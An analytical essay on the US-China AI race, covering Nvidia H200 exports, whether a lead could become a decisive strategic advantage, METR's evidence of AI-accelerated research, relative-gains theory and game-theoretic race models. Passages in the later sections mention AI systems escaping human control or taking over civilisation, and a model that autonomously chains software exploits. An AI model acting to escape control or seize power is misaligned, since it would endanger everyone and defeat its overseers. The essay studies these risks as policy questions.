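On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is Nvidia's second-best AI chip, and the government would collect a 25% fee on the sales, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could then buy legally. Sensible people called the decision both a victory and a disaster, and most of them were applying different definitions of winning, which makes the decision a good test of those definitions.

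Allowing H200 chip sales to China was a loss for anyone who cares about the United States reaching AGI first. Chris McGuire, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that American policy since 2022 had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and that a data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He thought China could possibly buy three million H200s in 2026. He estimated that this would at least triple the computing power China could add that year, and might let DeepSeek and others close the gap with the leading American labs.

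The deal was a loss in military terms too. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argued that it would strengthen China's growing armed forces. Horowitz says research shows that the Chinese military is looking for Nvidia chips.

By Sacks's measure the sale was a gain, at least on paper. Each H200 in China would be American technology and an order that Huawei did not get. The administration argued that Chinese firms with access to good American chips would have less reason to rush to replace them. Huang has argued for years that a ban strengthens Nvidia's Chinese competitors. He repeated the argument to Congress in December 2026, writing that "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He has an obvious interest in such sales, having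 once valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

But the technology stack has several layers, and a gain in one can be a loss in another. McGuire and Horowitz both feared that China would use the chips to build data centres for foreign customers and compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. McGuire imagined an "AI Belt and Road", after China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. A Kenyan company that rented Nvidia chips from Alibaba and ran Qwen on them would be using American hardware, but a Chinese cloud service and a Chinese model. Whether America would be winning there depends on whether one counts only the chips or also everything that runs on them, and Krishnan's definition includes both.

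If winning means adoption, the verdict on the sale of chips to China depends on whether the American aim is to use AI well or to use it better than China does. More chips would help Chinese companies run AI in their factories and offices, which could shrink any American advantage in adoption. The sale would have little effect on American adoption itself, since an American hospital could still use AI as long as Nvidia kept supplying American buyers, which the licensing conditions of January 2026 were meant to ensure.

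The two camps also disagreed about how Huawei's products compare with the H200. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Trump approved the sales after concluding that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. McGuire says the H200 is better than any chip Huawei plans to make for at least two years. Both could be true, because a system can link many weak chips together to match a smaller number of strong ones. But that requires Huawei to make more chips, and McGuire says its yearly output of computing power is a small fraction of Nvidia's. The critics have the stronger argument here, because a small number of comparable Huawei systems wouldn't make a large supply of H200s harmless.

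The outcome suited neither side. Within a week, Sacks told Bloomberg that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" (*China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that American licences were thought to allow each approved company up to 100,000 chips, and that Beijing required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without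 explanation.

So the three million chips never arrived, and China did not become dependent on Nvidia. This weakens the case for selling chips to China more than it weakens the case against. The plan was to slow China's chip industry by offering its customers better chips, which could work only if those customers were free to buy them. Beijing kept those chips out to protect Huawei, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of CFR had predicted something like this. She thought that years of American restrictions had made China fear dependence, and that a partial reopening would therefore only give it time to learn. Generous sales might have worked before 2022, when China had less reason to distrust its supplier, but by 2025 it was late to try.

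Beijing's decision to give up computing power now for independence later also suggests that it cares more about having its own technology stack in 2035 than about building the first AGI in 2027. It would be a strange decision for a government that expected the first AGI to determine the outcome of the whole contest.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In the strongest sense of winning, whoever builds the first AGI would settle everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If a lead in AI could become that, most other definitions of winning, such as market share abroad, would hardly matter, because the leading country could dictate terms to everyone.

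Few advocates of racing use Bostrom's term. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, but they are probably weaker. The United States arguably had robust military superiority over every other country in the 1990s and did not dominate the world completely. Military superiority could therefore be achievable even if complete domination is not, and some objections to racing apply only to the claim that domination is achievable.

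Mateusz's more useful contribution is to pull the case for racing apart into four claims that people usually run together:

- AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle.
- It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to get that advantage first.
- The United States can build such AI from where it stands now, and soon enough to justify the enormous investment.
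- Trying to build it is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even if rivals react by racing, sabotage or war.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the next. A person can easily believe that such AI is possible and still be horrified at the idea of any government owning it. Mateusz mentions the danger that power would concentrate in a small group of officials and their allied AI companies, who might then weaken the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. People can share that worry without thinking well of the Chinese government.

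Someone who would welcome American hegemony might still doubt that the United States can achieve it soon. The technology might be 30 years away, or real domination might require a larger advantage than any crash programme could produce. Mateusz notes that delay lowers the odds of success, because the longer the project takes, the more likely it is that accidents of history will determine who finishes first.

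Someone could think that America can gain a decisive lead within five years and still oppose trying, because other countries would notice the attempt. China might start a crash programme of its own, and if it believed that America was about to gain the power to dictate to it, it might attack first. Advocates of racing usually answer that China will race whatever America does, but as of the spring of 2026 there is little evidence for this. Mateusz observes that the commission that called for a Manhattan Project could make its own fear come true.

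The claim about America's best bet also assumes that the United States wants its values to dominate the future. Kahl has a more modest goal for competition, which is to keep the country safe, prosperous and in control of its own destiny alongside a China that will still be there. Someone with that goal might believe that a decisive advantage is possible, desirable and within reach, and still prefer a policy with less chance of catastrophe.

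### How a small lead might grow

The best argument that a lead could become decisive is that developers can use AI to do AI research. A better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, and that model speeds up the work again. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. If it goes far enough, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does today.

Suppose that two labs follow the same path, with the second always three months behind. Suppose also that a lab's research speed doubles each time its models improve by one step, meaning the amount of progress that used to take a year. The first step takes twelve months, the second six, and the third three. When the leader finishes the first step, its rival is a quarter of a step behind. Nine months later, the leader has finished three steps and its rival two. The rival is still three months behind, but that lag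 now equals a year of progress at the original speed, and it will soon equal more.

By November 2026 there was evidence that the process had begun. The testing group METR sent a small team into Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the calculation behind the estimate. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

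Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests put the figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's older models scored lower than they should have, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The team guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

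Readers can check only part of the evidence that AI R&D is accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) naively extended the trend and estimated that full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away, though he listed several ways this could be wrong.

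METR's findings are good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which was speculation a few years ago, but they don't show a leader leaving its rivals behind. If Anthropic's pace doubled in October 2025 and Chinese labs had kept their old pace, the gap should have widened a lot by now. Instead, the AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag on hacking tasks shrank over roughly that period, and Raschka's index had the best Chinese open model only about three months behind in December 2026. These figures leave out unreleased models, and labs now make more progress in three months than they used to, but the followers have so far accelerated along with the leaders.

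Anthropic says Chinese labs have talented researchers but stay close only because they get around the export controls and copy American models through distillation. If the United States stopped both, it might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, four to eight times the gap Raschka measured. Anthropic expects the advantage in chips to compound, because more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and AI models increasingly run the experiments. It cites an estimate that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

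The idea that America can lock in a lead is in some tension with the idea that the contest has no finish line. Anthropic's fronts also conflict in practice. The more widely American companies sell their best models, the more outputs Chinese labs have to copy. A company can protect a model by limiting it to itself and a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but then the model isn't widely used around the world.

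Mythos Preview is also an example of what a lead can provide. It could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Because an American company had it first, Firefox's makers used it to fix more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. That is a real benefit of being a few months ahead, but it falls far short of world domination. Anthropic hopes for similarly limited benefits from a lead of a year or two. It wants democracies to set the rules and to bargain with authoritarian states on good terms.

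### The case against a decisive lead

The most obvious difficulty is how closely Chinese labs have followed American ones. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that they have become aggressive fast followers, months behind at a fraction of the cost, which makes a sustained and decisive American lead unlikely. Anthropic would reply that they kept up because past controls were leaky. The rule of November 2026 closes one of the main leaks, so this reply can be tested. If the gap in months hasn't grown by the end of 2027, Anthropic's explanation will look weak.

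Nobody should plan as if we already knew how easily a country that falls behind in AI can catch up. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat this as an open question in their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that if catching up is easy, the contest is mostly about spreading American systems abroad before China spreads its own. If it is hard, protecting the chips and knowledge behind the best models matters more.

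Believers in a decisive lead can also answer that three months ahead of the fast followers might be enough. If AI eventually did years of research in that time, the leader could act before anyone caught up. But it would need more than ideas to act. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and industry, calls himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage" in a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes. He thinks America needs more power stations and factories, and that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* predicts that American robots may be smarter and safer but Chinese ones stronger and more durable, because China makes better motors and batteries. Even Sacks conceded part of this in 2025, when he told his audience that America's electricity grid had barely grown in a decade while China's had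 doubled.

Anthropic answers that advanced AI will also speed up research on chips and materials, and that a government can put a new military capability into use within weeks. Deployment that fast is believable for software, because a program that breaks into networks needs no factory and the country that has it can use it the same day. It is much less believable for drones and missiles, which have to be manufactured, and China manufactures more than any other country. If a short lead ever did prove decisive, it would probably be through cyberattack.

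It would then have to deal with China's nuclear arsenal, which is growing quickly and, in Kahl's view, is meant to reach parity with those of the United States and Russia. A country that can destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked doesn't have to obey that enemy, even if the enemy has better AI. To change that, AI would have to find nearly every hidden missile and submarine, shoot down nearly everything launched, or disable the chain of command, and it would have to work the first time. Missing 2% of a large arsenal could mean losing several cities. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could do it, using better sensors to track submarines and launchers and swarms of tiny drones to disable them. Nobody can rule that out for a technology that doesn't exist yet. But an American president would have to rely on it without a test, and it isn't clear what evidence would justify the risk.

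The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a partial precedent. The United States had just used two bombs, so nobody doubted that they worked, but it did not dictate terms to the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own.

Mateusz adds that strong countries have a poor record of imposing their will on weak ones. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he considers all three wars abject failures. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few dozen or few hundred inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. He asks how wide the gap between the United States and China would have to be for one to impose its will on the other, if a gap that wide isn't enough.

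The examples prove less than Mateusz wants. In Iraq, the American army removed the government within weeks, and the failure came afterward. North Sentinel stays independent because India chooses to leave it alone, and Mateusz grants that outsiders have little to gain there. In these cases the stronger side holds back largely for moral reasons, which his definition includes by asking whether America could impose its values at an "acceptable" cost. That test is fair for a democracy that wants to spread democracy, but it is much less reassuring about a state that would accept a higher cost, so the argument can't be used to show that domination is impossible.

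His doubts about self-improving AI are better founded. Nobody knows what conditions the process needs, how far it can go or whether it would produce what its sponsors want in time, and METR's findings narrow that uncertainty only a little. He also points out something both sides of the debate tend to overlook, which is that an AI system might be able to wreck or take over human civilisation and still be no use for making one country supreme, so doubting that anyone can win in Bostrom's sense is no reason to think the technology safe.

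### A split result

If no lead is decisive, someone still has to explain what America would do with an ordinary one. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing mostly just advise getting there first, and he names Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies as the exception. An ordinary lead might strengthen America's position in negotiations, or make it likely to win a war, though with heavy losses. It might also leave both countries better armed but neither able to strike, much as in the Cold War.

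In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs in January, Kahl argues that the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" form of AI bipolarity, with each country leading in different areas. He expects American firms to keep the best models and most of the computing power. He puts their share of the world's computing power at roughly 70%, compared with about 10% for Chinese companies. He expects China to gain ground in spreading cheaper, slightly weaker models around the world and in putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. In his conversation with Chivvis, he said AI in machines is where China is "most poised to completely eat our lunch".

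He thought that selling the H200 would make this split more likely, because China would get enough computing power to spread its own technology but not enough to take the lead. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, so that part of his reasoning has hardly been tested. The rest fits 2026 fairly well. At the end of the year, American companies still had the best models, and Chinese companies had the best models that anyone could download.

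Kahl's forecast depends on leads staying where they are, and he says that an edge in one area doesn't automatically become an edge in others. Anthropic expects the opposite, that the country with the most intelligent models will use them to pull ahead in chips, weapons, materials and sales. So far the evidence that AI speeds up research comes mainly from AI research itself, which is done on computers, where researchers can quickly test whether an idea works. Testing an idea takes longer in a factory that makes motors for robots. If AI also speeds up that kind of work, a lead in models will be worth far more than Kahl allows. If it doesn't, the United States could build AGI first and still buy its robots from China.

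## When one country's gain is the other's loss

Whether a Chinese advance in AI is an American loss depends first on which Americans are meant. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, investors in Anthropic and OpenAI probably lost a little, because some customers could now run a nearly equal model for the price of the computing. Those customers gained, and so did American companies whose business is hosting open models. The American government lost some leverage. It can restrict foreigners' use of a Claude model, as it did in June, but it cannot do the same with weights that people have already downloaded. A hospital in Nairobi got a good model that nobody can withdraw. For humanity as a whole, the release mattered mainly if it made a disaster more or less likely, and a disaster could start with a model from either country.

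Adding up different groups' gains and losses into a result for "America" requires deciding how much each group counts. People who say that America has lost usually judge from the point of view of the state, which wants power over its rival as well as prosperity.

Some of what the two countries compete for is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss. Market share, which is how the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measures winning, is an example. Shares always total 100%, so Huawei can't gain ten points unless other companies lose ten, even if everyone's sales double. The political science essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), following the scholar R. Harrison Wagner, compares anything that states might fight over to a dollar that two people have to divide, so that a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other.

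One country's gain is the other's loss when they compete for territory, or for chips while chips are scarce. This doesn't apply to a published model, because using a copy in Ohio takes nothing away from someone using a copy in Shanghai. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, point out that OpenAI could shut Chinese users out of its GPT models, but that one person's use of a model doesn't limit anyone else's, apart from the cost of running it. Models can therefore be positive-sum, meaning that both countries can gain from them. They can also be negative-sum, if an accident involving a model harms both countries.

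### How much a rival's gain should count

An absolute gain is how much better off a country is than before. A relative gain is how much it gains compared with its rival. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states care a great deal about the second, because no world government protects them and a partner who gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out and criticises the formula that Grieco used to express this:

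U = V − k(W − V)

V is your country's gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the weight you put on the gap between the two. U is how good the result is for your country, counting that gap.

Suppose a Chinese lab discovers a cheaper way to train models and publishes it, and the discovery is worth 6 to the United States and 10 to China. China gains 4 more than the United States, so U = 6 − 4k. An American who doesn't care about the gap (k = 0) counts the discovery as a gain of 6. At k = 1 it is still a gain of 2. It becomes a loss only if k exceeds 1.5, which means that a unit of China's advantage hurts more than 1.5 times as much as a unit of America's own gain helps.

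The break-even value of k is V/(W − V), so it depends on how evenly the two countries share the benefits. If the discovery were worth 9 to the United States instead of 6, it would be a loss only if k exceeded 9. If it were worth only 1, it would be a loss for any k above 0.11. Someone who calls every Chinese advance an American defeat must believe either that Americans get almost nothing from these advances or that the gap deserves a very large weight.

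Lieshout shows that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco intended. Grieco had written that a state will refuse to cooperate if it expects its partner to gain more. But if a state gains 25 units, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state should cooperate. Lieshout also criticizes Grieco for ignoring what would happen without the deal. A state facing destruction will join an alliance even if its ally gains more from it. Likewise, if a Chinese company would otherwise have bought slightly worse chips from Huawei, China's gain from buying Nvidia's is only the difference between the two.

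Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies, but he didn't say how large it should be in a given case. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that its size depends on whether the rival can turn its extra gains into force. A country has to watch the gap closely when war would do little enough damage to be tempting, but it can care mostly about its own gains when both sides would lose more in a war than either could win. In a later article, which the 2024 essay summarises, Powell added that scholars had confused cause and effect. He argued that a state's concern about relative gains results from how dangerous its surroundings are, so scholars should explain that concern rather than assume it.

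On Powell's view, no single k applies to AI. Americans have very little reason to mind if a Chinese model is better than theirs at translating novels, but a lot of reason to mind if it is better at breaking into power stations. Nuclear weapons should lower k for advantages that would matter only in an all-out war, since neither country can expect to survive one intact. They lower it less for cyberattacks, which a government might hope to get away with.

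Duncan Snidal argued, also in 1991, that relative gains matter most when there are only two countries, and much less as others join in. If the United States gives up a gain of 6 to keep China from gaining 10, it falls behind every country that takes the offer. An American ban on Chinese models could put American manufacturers at a disadvantage against German and Japanese ones that use them. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with Snidal and Powell, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the problem instead of confronting it, and that Powell had left out other reasons to worry about the gap.

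Snidal's argument fits the building of leading AI models poorly because two countries build nearly all of them. That contest is close to the two-player case in which he agrees that relative gains can block cooperation. His argument works better for the use of AI, where dozens of countries compete and a country that refused to learn from China would mostly benefit the others.

### Can a trading partner's progress make a country poorer?

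Even someone with a k of zero would count a Chinese advance as a loss if it made Americans poorer, but most economists expect it to make them richer. The best-known statement of this view is Paul Krugman's 1994 essay *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, written when Americans worried about Japan. Krugman objected to treating countries like companies. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals because Pepsi's workers buy very little of Coke's output and Coke buys nothing important from Pepsi, whereas countries are each other's customers and suppliers. When Japan became more productive, Americans got better and cheaper cars, and American living standards still depended almost entirely on domestic productivity.

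Ten years later, Paul Samuelson, another Nobel laureate, showed that this isn't guaranteed. Invented numbers make his argument easier to follow. Suppose an hour of American work produces 4 units of software or 1 machine, and an hour of Chinese work produces half a unit of software or half a machine. America is better at both, but especially at software, so it makes software and buys machines from China. If a machine trades for 2 units of software, an hour of American work buys 2 machines, twice as many as Americans could make themselves. China gains too, because an hour of its work buys 1 unit of software, twice as much as it could write itself.

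Suppose China gets better at making machines. Machines become cheaper and Americans gain, as Krugman would expect. But suppose instead that China learns to write 2 units of software an hour and gets no better at machines. To make one more machine, China must now give up 4 units of software, the same as America. Neither country has any reason to trade, so an hour of American work yields 1 machine again. China is richer, and America has lost everything it used to gain from trade.

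America sells AI models and China is learning to make them, so Samuelson's unpleasant case is the relevant one. But by his argument, America can't end up worse off than if it had never traded. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, about 0.2% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and only the part earned abroad is at risk from Chinese exports. American companies can also use Chinese models that are free to download. For now, the loss of national income is probably small, and the gain to users could easily exceed it. That could change if AI services became a large share of American exports.

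Samuelson didn't conclude that America should put up trade barriers. Krugman agreed that countries compete for status and power, and that a fast-growing rival rises in rank, but he denied that this makes anyone else poorer. A politician who accepts all of Krugman's economics can therefore still choose a high k for military reasons, but should then defend the choice on those grounds, not by appealing to jobs or living standards.

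### A race in which both can lose

Neither Grieco's formula nor the trade argument allows for an accident that ruins both countries. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the standard model of that danger in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). They imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI, and assume that it will transform the world.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

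A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity overlaps with Grieco's k. If a rival's victory gives the rival 1 and you 0.8, and your k is 0.5, his formula makes it worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 to you. That corresponds to an enmity of 0.3, if we ignore the extra satisfaction Grieco's formula would give you for being ahead.

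Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. It also lowers that payoff by ε/n, because each of the n teams has a 1 in n chance of winning and a winner now runs slightly more risk. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

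More enmity and more teams therefore mean less safety, while a larger µ means more, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Knowledge changes the results too. For two teams and µ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

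In the model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, it takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

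In the model, the risk also depends on the number of teams, whatever country they come from. With an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. People who speak only of a national race overlook part of the danger, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be three teams with reasons to cut corners even if China had none.

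These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on simplified rules. For example, the teams can't negotiate. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI companies are unlikely to end up with very little safety because they would all prefer other arrangements, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but its risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data didn't support the researchers' prediction that the size of this risk would affect behaviour. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's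 behaviour and fear of falling behind. The result suggests that warnings about danger may do little while the competition stays the same. But the experiment didn't test governments, and it is weaker evidence about a disaster that would hit both sides, because each participant's choices put only that participant at risk.

### When a Chinese first would be better for America

The payoffs in the race model also give a simple test of whether a Chinese victory is worse for the United States than an American one. If an American lab builds the first such AI, the result is worth s(US) to the United States, the chance that the AI is safe multiplied by 1. If a Chinese lab does, the result is worth s(China) × (1 − e). The Chinese victory is better for the United States only if

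s(China) × (1 − e) > s(US).

With no enmity (e = 0), Americans should prefer whichever lab is safer. If e is 0.3 and an American AI would be safe with probability 0.5, they should prefer a Chinese AI only if it would be safe with probability above about 0.71. If the American probability is 0.8, the Chinese one would have to be above about 1.14, which is impossible. Whenever s(US) exceeds 1 − e, Americans should prefer the American AI however safe the Chinese one is. There is a separate dispute about the actual values of e and the two safety levels, which depend on the Chinese government's aims and the labs' records.

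The test treats safety as fixed, but racing is likely to change it. Suppose America has a 60% chance of being first if it takes its time and an 80% chance if it races, e is 0.3, and either country's AI would have an 80% chance of being safe without a race. Taking its time is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.70. Racing is better only if the chance of safety in both countries stays above about 75%, so a five-point drop in safety cancels a twenty-point gain in the chance of being first. If Americans thought a safe Chinese victory was as bad as a disaster (e = 1), racing would be better as long as the chance of safety stayed above 60%.

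So people can disagree about racing just because they fear China to different degrees, or just because they expect haste to do different amounts of damage.

### Two games

The usual case for racing is that America should race whatever China does. If China holds back, America can get ahead by racing, and if China races, America must race to avoid falling behind. China can reason the same way. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, even though both would be better off if neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies this view of the race as a central assumption of people who want to race, and rejects it.

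Babic and Wong think that AI is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter will go after the stag if he trusts the others and settle for a rabbit if he doesn't. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a "trust dilemma" and assign numbers to its outcomes in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The table shows their numbers alongside the prisoner's dilemma from the essay on relative gains.

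| Result for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −1 | 10 |
| It races alone | 0 | 2 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −10 | 0 |
| Both race | −5 | 1 |

Only the comparisons within a column matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. In the stag hunt, each does better by doing what its rival does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back. Both countries prefer the second.

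The payoffs in the stag hunt determine how much trust cooperation requires. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so a country could cooperate even if it thought its rival would probably race. But this result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, p would have to exceed 1/2. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better even if the country were certain that its rival would hold back.

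Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a country gets if it races while its rival holds back. Babic and Wong show that two countries can share a model, and they list common interests such as avoiding mistakes in a military crisis. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because a government could accept all of it and still prefer to be the only one with superintelligence.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate which game the two countries are playing. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. In their model, each country either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe based on surveys of experts. They vary how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.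 The key variable is C, the harm from losing control of superintelligence, measured against a safe victory worth 1. Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors, they allow a catastrophe to be far worse than losing to the other side.

Both countries pause out of self-interest if C is high enough, and both race if it is low. In between, Roussel and colleagues find a stag hunt, and also a case in which the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe while the country behind takes the chance to overtake it. In a rough calculation with a 15% risk of catastrophe, even a country sure of coming first would expect 0.85 − 0.15C from racing, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7. People who think that losing control could mean human extinction will put C far above that, while those who picture something like a bad industrial accident will put it far below, in which case racing can be rational.

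### Four arguments that racing defeats itself

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls the race to AGI a suicide race. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay against Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, he argues that nobody is close to knowing how to control AGI, so whichever country builds it first will lose control of it and both countries will lose. He wants each country to ban such systems for its own sake and to compete over "tool AI", systems that do particular jobs under human control. In the race model's terms, he thinks s is close to zero for everyone, so it hardly matters how much the two countries dislike each other.

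Katzke and Futerman, who also oppose racing, give the best reply. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad. America will then build it, because on these assumptions it should hold back only if its own risk is higher than the chance that China goes ahead anyway. Tegmark's conclusion follows if loss of control is close to certain, but at 10% or 20% it depends on what China would do, which an agreement would be meant to settle.

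Katzke and Futerman argue from two assumptions that they say advocates of racing must hold: that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. But if China knows it, China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it finishes, by sabotage or even a limited attack. America could avoid that risk if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be nobody to race. America could try to keep the project secret, which seems hopeless for something so large. Or China might not interfere because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

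They argue that the conditions that would make a lead decisive also create the other dangers. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control of it. If America kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup easier. They conclude that the game is a stag hunt, because both countries would rather hold back together than race.

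The argument's weak point is that it applies only to people who accept its premises. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and they exempt the more common American aim of keeping a general technological lead. Someone who wants that lead for better cyberdefence, and doubts that any lead can be decisive, can reject the whole argument. Even people who believe in a decisive advantage can dispute how likely the dangers are. If America thought it could build superintelligence safely and that China wouldn't dare attack, racing alone might look better than mutual restraint, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

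Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the two countries should cooperate because they are close in AI. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent is at the starting line should run. If both are at the starting line and can agree to call the race off, they should. Likewise, a country that fears being dominated more than it wants to dominate should want a truce more as its rival catches up. Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries jointly run a laboratory, which would have to stay ahead of all others, so that neither gets the best AI first.

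Their argument requires the two sides to be roughly level and a truce to be possible. It isn't clear that a country three months ahead should consider itself level. Roussel and colleagues also find that countries are most tempted to race when they are roughly level, which is also when the leader in the Armstrong model is least careful. These results are compatible because a close race makes an agreement both more valuable and more tempting to break.

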